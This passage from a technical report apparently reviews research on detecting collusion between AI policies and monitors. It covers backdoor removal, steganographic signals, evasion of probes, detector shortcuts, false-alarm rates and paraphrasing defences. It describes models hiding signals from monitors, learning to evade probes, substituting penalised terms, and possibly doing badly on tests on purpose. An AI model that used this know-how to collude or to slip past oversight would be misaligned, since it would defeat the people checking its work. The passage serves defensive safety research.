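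The smaller the distance, the less often the other trigger still worked. The rank correlation between distance and how often the trigger worked, which would be 1 if they always rose and fell together, was 0.875 and 0.929 on the two Llama models and 0.945 and 0.904 on the two Qwen models. It was lower on Gaperon, at 0.695 and 0.721. A trigger usually kept working until the distance fell below some threshold and then quickly stopped working, so slightly weaker training might have shown no transfer.

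These correlations are of limited use to a developer. Each point is one moment in a training run, and points from the same run are not independent. More importantly, the calculation needs texts that contain trigger b and a model from which b has already disappeared, so a developer cannot do it for an unknown signal. The developer could still use the measure on the red team's signals to see which families need similar changes and which might deserve separate training.

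Another limitation is that the eight backdoors produce different behaviours but have the same form of trigger, three rare words in ordinary text. As collusion signals, they would all belong to one family. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore strings of strange words. Collusion signals all lead to approval but can take different forms, such as a layout or a choice of synonym.

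The researchers ran one small test with a different kind of trigger, replacing the positive backdoor's three trigger words with a row of ten emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers point out that the French and positive backdoors were a poor pair to test, because transfer between them had been limited even when both triggers were words. It is still unclear whether removal transfers between different kinds of trigger.

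Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which a developer adds known backdoors to a model and then removes them in the hope of removing unknown ones too. A developer could try this with collusion signals on a copy of the monitor. But if the removal only partly worked, the developer would have taught the monitor to collude on signals it did not recognize before. Training an ordinary monitor to report or ignore signals avoids this risk.

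### Honesty confined to suspected tests

Even if willingness to report carries over to every held-out family of signals, a monitor that reports only when it suspects it is being tested will do well in all these experiments but badly in deployment.

The best-known precedent is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when a trigger indicated real use, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. Rivera and colleagues recount that adversarial training could hide the backdoor without removing it. The same might have happened to the corrected monitors, because the experiment on them did not test whether retraining had removed the rule for colluding or only suppressed it.

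Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a less deliberate version of the problem. Earlier work had shown that a model trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, may behave badly in many other settings. Mixing in good examples appears to prevent this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary test questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. But when the instructions asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

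In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Correcting a monitor is more like a third experiment, in which the good training came after the bad. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the request for Python was added, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%. The later training had removed most of the fault, but the ordinary questions did not reveal what was left.

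These models did not need to suspect a test, because their behaviour depended on whether a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training. The practical result is similar, since a monitor could report signals in prompts that look like the red team's exercises and still fail to report them in prompts that resemble the setting where it learned to collude. Rivera and colleagues drew their main results from formats that the collusion training had not used. This is a good test of how widely the correction spread, but collusion might have persisted more in the original formats, so someone who retrains a model organism should test it in both. The developer of a real monitor does not know where collusion might have arisen, and the best substitute is to test it in a wide range of contexts taken from actual use.

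To check whether the monitor's recall depends on suspecting a test, the developer can place held-out signals in copies of real work and record whether the monitor's reasoning mentions a possible test. Suppose the monitor reads 200 outputs containing these signals and mentions a possible test in 150 cases. If it reports 135 of those signals and 20 of the other 50, its overall recall is 77.5%, but its recall is only 40% when it doesn't mention a test. The 40% figure is the better guide to how the monitor will behave in use.

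The comparison can mislead if the outputs that look like tests also have more obvious marks, so the developer should show the monitor the same marked work twice, once in a setting that looks artificial and once in a realistic one. Different scores in the two settings are a reason for concern, but equal scores show only that the monitor did not respond to this particular change of setting. A monitor that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one, since recent models can do a good deal of thinking without writing it down.

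### Substitutes for penalised signals

So far the policy's signals have stayed the same while the monitor changed. But if the developer uses the monitor's reports to train the policy, the policy's signals may change too.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can happen in a model's written reasoning. The researchers rewarded small models for solving a task and penalised them for using certain words or symbols that the task normally requires. In an arithmetic task, a model replaced the forbidden symbol with another way of expressing the same operation. The researchers extended the list of forbidden terms twice, to about 70, and each time the model switched to a term that was not on the list.

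In a second task, the model had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips without naming its two sides, and it learned to use arbitrary stand-ins for the names. When the researchers forced it to begin its reasoning with a fixed stand-in, its accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing, which shows that it was using the stand-ins to track the coin. The model learned to use stand-ins in only one of the three final runs.

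A third task used stories and penalized the model for naming the characters. The model began to refer to characters indirectly, including those whose names it had never seen in training. It had learned a general way to avoid names, not just a replacement for each penalized name.

The penalty came from a program that searched for exact strings, which is much easier to evade than a language model that reads for meaning. The stand-ins were also not well hidden. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) classes them as encoded reasoning because the model made no attempt to make the text look innocent. It also found that models learn to hide a known message in ordinary text more easily than they learn to reason in hidden form. A collusion signal requires only the easier skill, because the policy only has to convey one thing and doesn't need to reason in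 the hidden text.

This is a second reason to keep the monitor's reports out of the policy's training. The developer can apply the same pressure by accident if it trains several versions of a policy and keeps the one that sets off the fewest reports, because that may be the version whose signals the monitor cannot recognise.

Adversarial training puts similar pressure on the monitor by reducing its reward when it fails to report the red team's signals. A colluding monitor could report those signals but still act on others. Testing on held-out families of signals can reveal this, provided the monitor knows signals from those families.

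### The 2024 theorem on preventing collusion

Motwani and colleagues state a theorem that seems to rule out much of this work. According to the theorem, suppressing hidden messages through black-box optimisation (training that adjusts a model based on its outputs) is "generally intractable" if two agents share enough knowledge or if what they share is unknown.

The argument concerns the sending agent. Let m be the information that the developer wants to keep the agent from passing on, u the agent's output, and k any knowledge the agent shares with the receiver. The developer needs to eliminate I(u; m | k), the information that u gives about m to someone who knows k. The obvious approach, training the agent until the mutual information I(u; m) is zero, may not be enough. If m and k are independent, I(u; m | k) is never smaller than I(u; m) and may be much larger.

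A one-bit example shows the difference. Let m be 1 if the work is flawed and 0 if it is sound, and let k be a random bit that both models know. The policy adds a mark exactly when m and k differ. Averaged over k, the mark is equally common in flawed and sound work, so I(u; m) = 0. Someone who knows k can tell from the mark whether the work is flawed, so I(u; m | k) is one bit if flawed and sound work are equally common. Training that measures only I(u; m) would therefore leave this policy uncorrected.

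To reduce the second quantity, the developer has to know k or cover all its possible values. If the models share a string of n random bits, there are 2ⁿ possible values, which is more than a million for n = 20. The problem can remain even when the developer knows everything the sender knows, because with public-key methods the sender needs only a public key, and only the receiver has the private key that reveals the message.

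The theorem therefore assumes that the shared knowledge is large or unknown, that the agents can use it, and that the developer works only from outputs. In the strongest case, it also assumes that the agents have already learned perfectly secure steganography. The proof is fairly informal. It shows that the obvious objective can fail and argues that the better one may be intractable, but does not prove how much computation any method would need. It also does not show that training can never make collusion rarer. Simple marks that two models might guess involve much less shared knowledge than a random key.

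The theorem also does not cover training the receiver, which can already read the code and might learn to report it. Outputs that appear to contain no information about a policy's misbehaviour are no reassurance, because the theorem shows that they can still contain everything the monitor needs to know. For the same reason, a developer cannot test the monitor on every possible key to confirm that it would report such a code, and has to rely on how well the monitor's willingness to report carries over from the signals the developer can test.

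## Checking for shortcuts and false alarms

A monitor can report the right outputs for the wrong reason through shortcut learning, in which a model learns a feature that accompanies the correct answer in its training data instead of the one the developer wants it to detect. For example, a red-team program that adds marks to code may also tidy the comments in every file it changes. A monitor could then score perfectly on this data by reporting files with tidy comments. In use, it would miss signals in files with untidy comments and raise false alarms about honest programmers who write tidy ones.

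The topic can be a shortcut too, if most of the marked examples come from payment software. Instructions can also be a shortcut, because researchers often produce colluding models by telling them to collude. A detector may then learn to recognise models that have received such an instruction, whether or not they follow it. Testing on a held-out family won't expose a shortcut if the program, topic or instruction behind it appears in both the training and the test data.

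### What AUROC measures

Most studies of detectors report AUROC, which is the AUC of the previous section. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for reporting moves. With a tie counting as half, the formula is

AUROC = P(real > innocent) + ½ P(real = innocent)

Suppose two marked outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The marked output scores higher in five of the six pairs of one marked and one innocent output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

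AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform in use. For example, a monitor that scores 2% of innocent outputs above every signal and the rest below every signal has an AUROC of 0.98. But if the developer allows false alarms on only 1% of innocent outputs, the threshold has to be higher than every signal's score, so the monitor catches nothing.

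### Position and length as shortcuts

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found shortcuts in another kind of monitor. They studied probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect prompt injections in the material an agent reads. The usual test compares the moment just after an agent has read an attack with other moments from the same runs, but those moments also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text has just arrived. A simple classifier that used only position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

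Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on two kinds of harmless case. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the attack. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. In applications the probes had trained on, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes across six open models. After they added such cases to the training data, the figures fell to 17% and 11%.

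Both additions were necessary. In a separate comparison, adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probes still flagged 37% of twins. A signal monitor can get the same two kinds of example from the four-cell data set described earlier and innocent text that resembles a signal.

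The training look-alikes all used one attack format, and the improved classifier still flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other formats. In applications absent from its training data, it also caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. A developer who adds harmless cases to the training data should therefore measure both recall and the false-alarm rate again.

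### NARCBench and the case for reading activations

Probes are attractive for detecting collusion because the text may contain no evidence of it. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that secret collusion may limit what a monitor can learn from transcripts. Encoding or decoding a hidden signal should still change how a model processes the text, and a probe may detect that change. The theorem on perfectly secure messages does not rule this out, because it covers only readers with access only to the text.

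They built a benchmark called NARCBench to test the idea. It has three parts:

- Core has 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a choice and vote. In half of the 100 runs, some of them first agree in private to push a particular option.
- Transfer has 72 runs in six other settings, including sabotaged code reviews and manipulated share prices.
- Stego has 40 runs of a blackjack game. In half of them, one agent counts cards and tells a partner when to bet more, using a code for ordinary table talk that the two have just invented.

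A probe trained on Core scores each agent, and a rule combines these scores into a group score. One rule takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a group with exactly two colluders.

For each of four open models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games without training on blackjack. Models that read the transcripts did far worse. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 colluding games even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, a Claude Sonnet 5 judge told to look for suspicious behaviour marked every run as collusion.

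The near-perfect score somewhat overstates the performance a developer could expect, because the best method varied between models and tasks and the developer would have to choose one in advance. The probes also generalized only partly to agents that colluded without being told to. In one such environment, the agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a text monitor would also have had little evidence to detect.

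### Agents that refuse to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction instead of the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that receive the instruction and refuse it.

The experiment reuses the 50 Core scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running on the open model Qwen3-14B. The agents talk in public for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a target that the evidence does not support. Colluders receive a private instruction to steer the group towards the target without anyone noticing. If there are two or more colluders, they also share a private channel. Refusers get the same instruction and invitation, plus a sentence saying they have decided not to take part.

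Other groups also resemble colluders. In some, agents coordinate privately for an honest purpose. In others, agents openly prefer the target or face open pressure to choose it because of cost. Every instruction has five wordings, and each probe is tested on scenarios and wordings left out of its training.

The main results for individual agents were:

| Probe | Groups compared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
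| NARCBench recipe | Colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
| Trained with refusers and other look-alikes | Colluders and refusers | 1.00 |
| Trained with refusers and other look-alikes | Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 |
| Trained on free choices | Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Trained with refusers and other look-alikes | Agents with a collusive goal in their weights and agents fine-tuned on honest replies | 0.995 |

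The NARCBench recipe trains a probe only on colluders and honest agents. The probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers, scoring 0.46. AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal, had the same weakness. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The new probe, trained with refusers as innocent examples, separated them from colluders perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But a refuser's prompt contains an extra sentence, which the probe could have used as another shortcut. To check for this, the researchers ran the same messages through the model again without the instruction or the private conversation, and the AUROC fell to 0.61.

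Without the instruction, the AUROC fell less in three repeat experiments, to 0.75 on a code-review task, 0.77 on Qwen3-32B and 0.80 on Mistral-Small-24B. Removing the instruction also gives the probe inputs unlike those it trained on, which could explain part of the fall. A further comparison avoids this problem by using episodes in which the colluders had the instruction but neither agreed to a plan nor voted for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of those episodes, compared with 90% when the colluders acted and 5% for refusers. Its score evidently depended mostly on the prompt and partly on what the agents did.

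### Votes and public statements

Mohsin and Rahman found that the timing of the test also leaked the answer. NARCBench scores an episode after the vote, and successful collusion by definition includes votes for the target. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for the target, without using a model, reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it caught nothing before the vote. The scores of two language models that judged the transcripts fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. The researchers therefore scored every attempt before the vote, including those that later failed.

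They also checked whether the text monitors were weak or had too little evidence. A separate model labelled which option each message argued for, and a classifier used these labels to look for collusion. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of attempts, compared with 86% for the probe trained with refusers. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so a monitor that looked for such arguments had nothing to find. The probe did better largely because it could read activations that the private instruction had influenced.

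### Free choices and goals in the weights

To find out whether activations also contain the agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. 1,802 agents colluded and 560 refused. All had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups could not rely on the instruction. The probe reached 0.73 on colluders and refusers from the main experiment, with the instruction removed, so the decision does leave some trace in the activations.

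The probe was still too weak to use as an alarm. It caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding several kinds of harmless agents to its training data raised this to only 45%, even though the AUROC was then 0.91. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private. Training on more agents that had chosen to collude did not help.

In the last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies with the instruction removed, which put the goal into its weights. They fine-tuned another copy on honest coordinators' replies. No prompt mentioned collusion, yet the probe trained on instructed agents separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.995. Its AUROC was 0.991 on messages the colluders wrote before any of them had argued for the target in public.

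That result suggests that probes may detect a collusive goal wherever it came from. However, the colluders' replies could have left some other trace in the weights, such as a style, and the test covered only ten scenarios. The old threshold also failed, because the probe flagged every group with the planted goal but also 21% of groups with the honest copy and 28% of those with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in this test but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

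Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused. If so, a developer might use a probe on a monitor whose instructions are known not to contain such a goal, as a warning that the monitor has acquired one elsewhere. But on published episodes of collusion that arose without an instruction to collude, their probe scored 0.50, while a simple count of words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their plans openly.

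### A checklist for signal monitors

Most of these controls also apply to a monitor that reports signals, whether the developer uses the monitor's written reports or a probe on its activations. The table lists adapted versions of them, plus a control for the red team's style.

| Control | How to apply it to a signal monitor | Shortcut or error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the outcome | Remove later test results and other reviewers' verdicts, and include signals that failed to win approval | Detecting the result of collusion |
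| Include refusers | Tell some readers about the mark and ask them to approve it, but have them refuse | Detecting that a reader knows about the mark |
| Remove the instruction | Score the same outputs without the prompt that asked for the mark | Detecting the red team's request |
| Allow a free choice | Give every policy the same prompt and let it decide whether to leave the mark | Detecting the prompt instead of the choice |
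| Use a baseline without a language model | Try to predict the mark from length, file type and number of comments | Detecting simple differences between the groups |
| Add twins and look-alikes | Test the same work without the mark, and innocent work with similar features | Detecting the topic or anything unusual |
| Make a placebo edit | Have the red team's program make a harmless change without adding a mark | Detecting the program's style |
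| Measure what the text contains | Search for the mark with a program that knows it | Blaming the monitor for a mark that is missing |
| Plant the habit in the weights | Fine-tune a policy to leave the mark with no instruction | Detecting only instructed signals |
| Reset the threshold | Use innocent work of the kind that the monitor will read | A false-alarm rate that holds only in the laboratory |

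The placebo edit takes little work and can change how we interpret a good result. Suppose a monitor reports a signal in 90% of marked programs and 4% of untouched ones. If it also reports one in 70% of programs with a placebo edit, most of its success comes from recognising the red team's program, and the mark itself accounts for at most 20 percentage points.

Monitors that refuse to collude are most useful in the earlier test of willingness, where the monitor's instructions include a request to approve marked work. A probe that seems to detect collusion in this test might only detect that the monitor has read the request. The developer should therefore compare the monitors that comply to those that received the same request and still reported the mark.

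Thresholds need a separate check even when a probe still ranks cases well. Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between the committee and code-review tasks and found AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.966. But a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Resetting it requires only innocent examples from the new task. Warnings can also shift the scores. When the researchers told agents that a monitor was reading their activations, recall fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

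### Detectors of hidden text

Detectors built specifically to find hidden messages may not be ready to replace a trained monitor. Yan and colleagues review 60 methods but list only five that developers can adapt to large language models. They also rely on the results that each method's inventors reported and don't test the methods against one another under the same conditions.

The published tests are narrow. Researchers used short Twitter posts for 46 of the methods, film reviews for 43 and news articles for 31, and many methods used more than one of these. Researchers usually take the innocent texts from these collections and have a language model write the ones with hidden messages. A detector could therefore do well by telling human writing from machine writing, which would be useless for monitoring a policy because a model writes all its outputs, whether or not they carry a signal. The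 most common measures, such as accuracy and F1, also suit tests with about as many hidden messages as innocent texts, but the proportions in actual use are far from equal.

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, ran a test closer to what a developer needs. Two open models wrote all the innocent texts, and the researchers made versions of them with hidden messages. They trained a detector on nine topics and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for every topic. The detector had seen each kind of signal in training, so only the topic was new:

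| Signal family | AUROC | Recall at about 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 0.99 | 49% |
| Word choice | 0.73 | 1% |

At this threshold, the detector caught 51 of 104 texts from the generated-text family and one of 104 from the word-choice family. It also flagged one of the 104 innocent texts. With a looser threshold, the detector caught more, but the system then altered about a third of the innocent texts.

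The difference is probably due largely to message length. The generated texts carried one hidden bit per token, while the word-choice texts carried one to four bits in total. The 1% recall may therefore be more relevant to a one-bit collusion signal. The generation method was also relatively crude and, unlike a perfectly secure method, did not preserve the model's probabilities.

The study also shows how an overall score can make a weak detector look good. The overall F1 score was 0.893, but a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.857, because three-quarters of the test texts had hidden messages. The 0.893 also included a third family that a simple scanner always caught.

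Detectors of hidden data in images can also fail when the type or source of the images changes. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) reports that the accuracy of leading detectors fell to about 50%, or chance, when the test images came from a different collection. *Stego Battlefield* found that a change in the type of picture could defeat a detector even when the hiding method stayed the same.

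A model can also learn to evade detection. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found that probes flagged all five models trained to hide messages. After further training to evade the probes, none of the models were flagged, but the probes flagged all five again on a specially designed test set. Passing a probe on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding anything, especially if its developer used that probe to select or train it.

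### False alarms among a million outputs

The introductory section showed that false alarms can far outnumber true reports when signals are rare, a concern that Dimgba and Williams trace to work by Axelsson in 2000 on alarms for computer intrusions. Let b be the share of outputs that carry a signal, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The share of reports that are correct, called precision, is

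precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

Mohsin and Rahman's live alarm caught 93% of collusion attempts at a target of 1% false alarms, mostly by detecting the instruction. Suppose a signal monitor did equally well on real signals. It reads a million outputs, of which 100 carry one:

- True reports: 0.93 × 100 = 93
- False reports: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999, or about 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the reports are correct. Checking them all would take a person about 840 hours at five minutes each. For half the reports to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0093%, or one in 10,750 innocent outputs.

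Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and recall. When Mohsin and Rahman lowered the false-alarm rate of their strongest probe from 1% to 0.1%, its recall fell from 86% to 70%. On the same million outputs, the probe would then produce 70 true reports and about 1,000 false ones.

A second check can reduce the work. If it confirms 90% of the true reports and only 1% of the false ones, about 84 true and 100 false reports remain. This assumes that the second check is no more likely to make a mistake on innocent outputs that the monitor flagged than on other innocent outputs. But an innocent program that happens to contain an exact copy of a mark could trigger both. The developer can also group reports by the mark that the monitor quotes. Because a policy has to reuse its signal, a mark that keeps appearing in flawed work but rarely in sound work deserves attention first.

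Shortcuts add directly to the work of checking flagged items. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, at the default threshold and with attacks in 1% of the material, their standard probe would send a median of 315,000 items per million to a second check. Their improved probe would send 74,000. At one second per item, the checks would take about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for the improved one.

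### How much a test without misses proves

A monitor that reports every signal in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a result satisfies

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a miss, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. After 30 tests without a miss, that upper limit is about 10%. A single miss in n tests raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

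The limit holds only if the tests are independent, and repeated tests of one signal are not independent tests of its family. Testing ten programs for each of 30 signals may provide little more information about the family than 30 tests would, so the limit could be closer to 10% than to 1%.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. NARCBench's Transfer part has 36 honest runs, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 8%. To show that a monitor's rate is below 0.01%, roughly the rate needed in the example of a million outputs, a developer would have to test it on 30,000 independent innocent outputs with no false alarms.

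The limit also applies only to the mix of signals in the test. With 60 different signals from each of five families and no misses, the limit is 1% for the mix but 5% for any one family. For a family that the red team never thought of, n is zero and the test gives no limit.

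## Paraphrasing inputs before the monitor reads them

Before the monitor reads the policy's output, a model called the rewriter paraphrases it. This can remove a signal that lies in the wording, even if nobody has thought of that signal. Training the monitor to report signals, by contrast, depends on the red team's ideas.

Paraphrasing helps most against codes that the policy and monitor agreed on in advance. Even a perfectly secure scheme hides its message in the choice of tokens, so a paraphraser that chooses its own tokens will usually scramble the message. But researchers have also designed schemes that survive paraphrasing.

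Paraphrasing removes signals without anyone noticing them, so the developer gets no warning about the policy. The monitor also judges a different text from the one people will use, so a paraphrasing mistake can lead to a wrong verdict.

### Choosing the rewriter

The rewriter should not be a copy of the policy or the monitor. A copy that is inclined to collude could recognise the signal and keep it, or add one of its own. A model from another developer is less likely to recognise the signal, though it has to understand the work well enough to reword it accurately.

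An independent model may remove hidden signals better or worse than the model that wrote them. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) had three open models hide messages in their reasoning, then compared each model's own rewriting with a fourth model's. On mathematics problems, the share of messages that survived the fourth model's rewriting was 38 percentage points lower than with self-rewriting for one model, but 11 and 29 points higher for the other two. A developer should try several rewriters on the red team's signals before choosing one.

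It also matters how the rewriter changes the words. Suppose a signal depends on whether the policy writes "big" or "large". A rewriter that always swaps the two words changes every instance but preserves the signal, because a reader could learn to read it the other way round. A rewriter that always writes "large", or picks one of the two at random, removes it. If the rewriter swaps the words with probability q, each choice can still carry up to

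1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

If a rewriter swaps a choice between two options with probability q, the choice can carry up to one bit when q is 0 or 1, and nothing when q is 0.5. At q = 0.4 it can carry only about 0.03 bits, but a policy can repeat its signal. If the policy makes the same choice in 101 places and the rewriter swaps each one independently with probability 0.4, a reader who goes by the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Removing most of a signal may therefore not be enough in a long output.

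Code needs more care, because a small change in wording can change what a program does. A model that rewrites a whole program might repair a flaw in the policy's code without mentioning it. The monitor would then approve the repaired copy while the flawed original went live. Ordinary tests may not reveal the difference, since a backdoor often responds only to an input that the tests don't include. One remedy is to deploy the rewritten program instead, but then the rewriter's work also needs checking.

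It is safer to let the model reword only the comments and explanations, and to leave the program to conventional tools that can rename variables or reformat lines without changing what the program does. The next section covers this kind of standardisation. If a model does rewrite the program, the red team should first plant flaws that it knows how to trigger, then check whether each one still works afterwards. If 12 of 100 flaws disappear, the monitor can't find those 12 in the rewritten program.

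### The steganographic gap

To compare rewriters, a developer needs to measure how much hidden information gets through. The classical definition of steganography compares a suspicious text with innocent ones, but nobody has a set of a policy's outputs known to be innocent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two readers with similar abilities, an insider who knows the code and an outsider who doesn't. If a text helps the insider more than the outsider, it probably contains something that only the insider can use.

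Both readers do a task with known answers. Let X be what they know beforehand, Z the policy's text, Y the correct answer, and u(Y, c) the score for giving the answer c. A reader can use any decision rule d from a set V, which depends on its abilities and on whether it knows the code. Its best average scores without and with the text are

U(Y | X) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X))]

U(Y | X, Z) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X, Z))]

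The benefit of the text to that reader is I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X), and the steganographic gap is

Δ = I(insider) − I(outsider)

Dividing the gap by the insider's benefit gives a normalised gap of 1 − I(outsider)/I(insider). If the insider benefits and the gap is positive, this is the share of the insider's benefit that the outsider can't get.

For example, suppose half of a policy's programs contain a planted flaw, and both readers have to say which ones:

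| | Accuracy without the program | Accuracy with the program | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Outsider | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75. If the insider's accuracy falls to 62% after rewriting and the outsider's stays at 60%, the gap is only 2 points. But a blank page would have a gap of zero, so the developer should also check that the outsider's benefit hasn't fallen.

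The red team's acceptance test uses the same double subtraction, but with counts of approvals for marked and unmarked work instead of counts of correct answers with and without the text. The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task, not on its length in bits. A long hidden poem would produce no gap, but a single bit can produce a large one if it reveals which programs are flawed.

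According to Anwar and colleagues, three conditions have to hold:

- The developer can intercept the text and show it separately to both readers.
- The developer can assess each reader's response in a controlled setting, without irreversible effects.
- The hidden information affects the reader's decisions during the test.

A developer can usually meet the first two conditions when testing a monitor, because it can replay saved outputs without acting on the monitor's verdicts. The third condition is not met if a signal is a request for the monitor to approve something the policy will submit next week.

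The developer also needs an insider. For the red team's signals, it can create one by explaining the code to a model. For a code that only the policy and monitor know, the insider has to be the suspected monitor, which could deliberately do badly on the test. Anwar and colleagues argue that doing this undetected is harder than it sounds, because a monitor that ignored the text completely would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to match the outsider's score without knowing which outsider the developer had chosen.

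### Tests of the gap

Anwar and colleagues began with artificial cases in which they knew how much the outsider could read. An open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, wrote out its reasoning for three sets of problems. The insider saw the original reasoning, while the outsider saw a copy in which a simple cipher disguised some of the words. When the outsider was another copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words disguised to 1 with all of them disguised. A smaller outsider produced negative gaps when few words were disguised, because it was worse at solving the problems alone and so gained more from reading the reasoning.

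They then trained three models on Skaf and colleagues' coin-tracking task, one using no codewords, one using two and one using four. Reading the four-codeword model's reasoning raised that model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the two-codeword model's by 37, a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 when the outsider was the model that knew no codewords, and close to zero when insider and outsider were the same model.

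The number of unknown codewords didn't determine the gap. The normalised gap was 0.29 between the two-codeword and four-codeword models, and 0.70 between the model without codewords and the two-codeword model, although the first model in each pair lacked two of the second's codewords. A developer therefore has to measure what an outsider can work out, not just compare lists of codes.

In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it planted backdoors in programs, and the readers had to recover the input that activated each backdoor. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller when the outsider was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family behave similarly. Using an outsider from the policy's own family may therefore make a text seem easier for outsiders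 to read than it is.

The gap also depends on the task. A cipher that disguised words but not numbers hardly changed the gap when the readers had to solve mathematics problems, but raised it sharply when they had to spot remarks about being tested. A developer that measured the gap only on mathematics problems would have missed most of what the cipher concealed.

A gap of zero also doesn't rule out collusion. In one experiment, a model learned to write favourable or unfavourable summaries of loan applications depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning it. An untrained model predicted the loan decision from the tone as well as the trained one did, with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. A policy and monitor could collude through a cue like tone, which any capable reader can use, though an honest reader would have a better chance of noticing it than a hidden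 cue.

### How freely to rewrite

Paraphrasing may leave a signal in place if it changes too little, or damage the content if it changes too much. Anwar and colleagues measured both effects with six signals in loan summaries. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to hide a signal about the applicant's nationality in each summary, and separately trained it to read each summary and accept or reject the application. In this artificial data, nationality determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances alone allowed only about 70% accuracy. Before paraphrasing, the reader that knew the code made the correct decision every time.

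The untrained version of the same model then reworded 1,000 summaries for each signal. The mild instructions were to keep every detail and use a standard style. The aggressive instructions were to disrupt formatting, word choice, sentence structure and unusual characters while keeping the content. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the insider and an outsider trained on ordinary summaries.

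| What carried the signal | Insider's accuracy, mild rewriting | Insider's accuracy, aggressive rewriting | Gap before rewriting | Gap after aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of headings | 100% | 61% | 52 | 13 |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% | 34 | 8 |
| Choice of one word | 84% | 38% | 28 | −32 |
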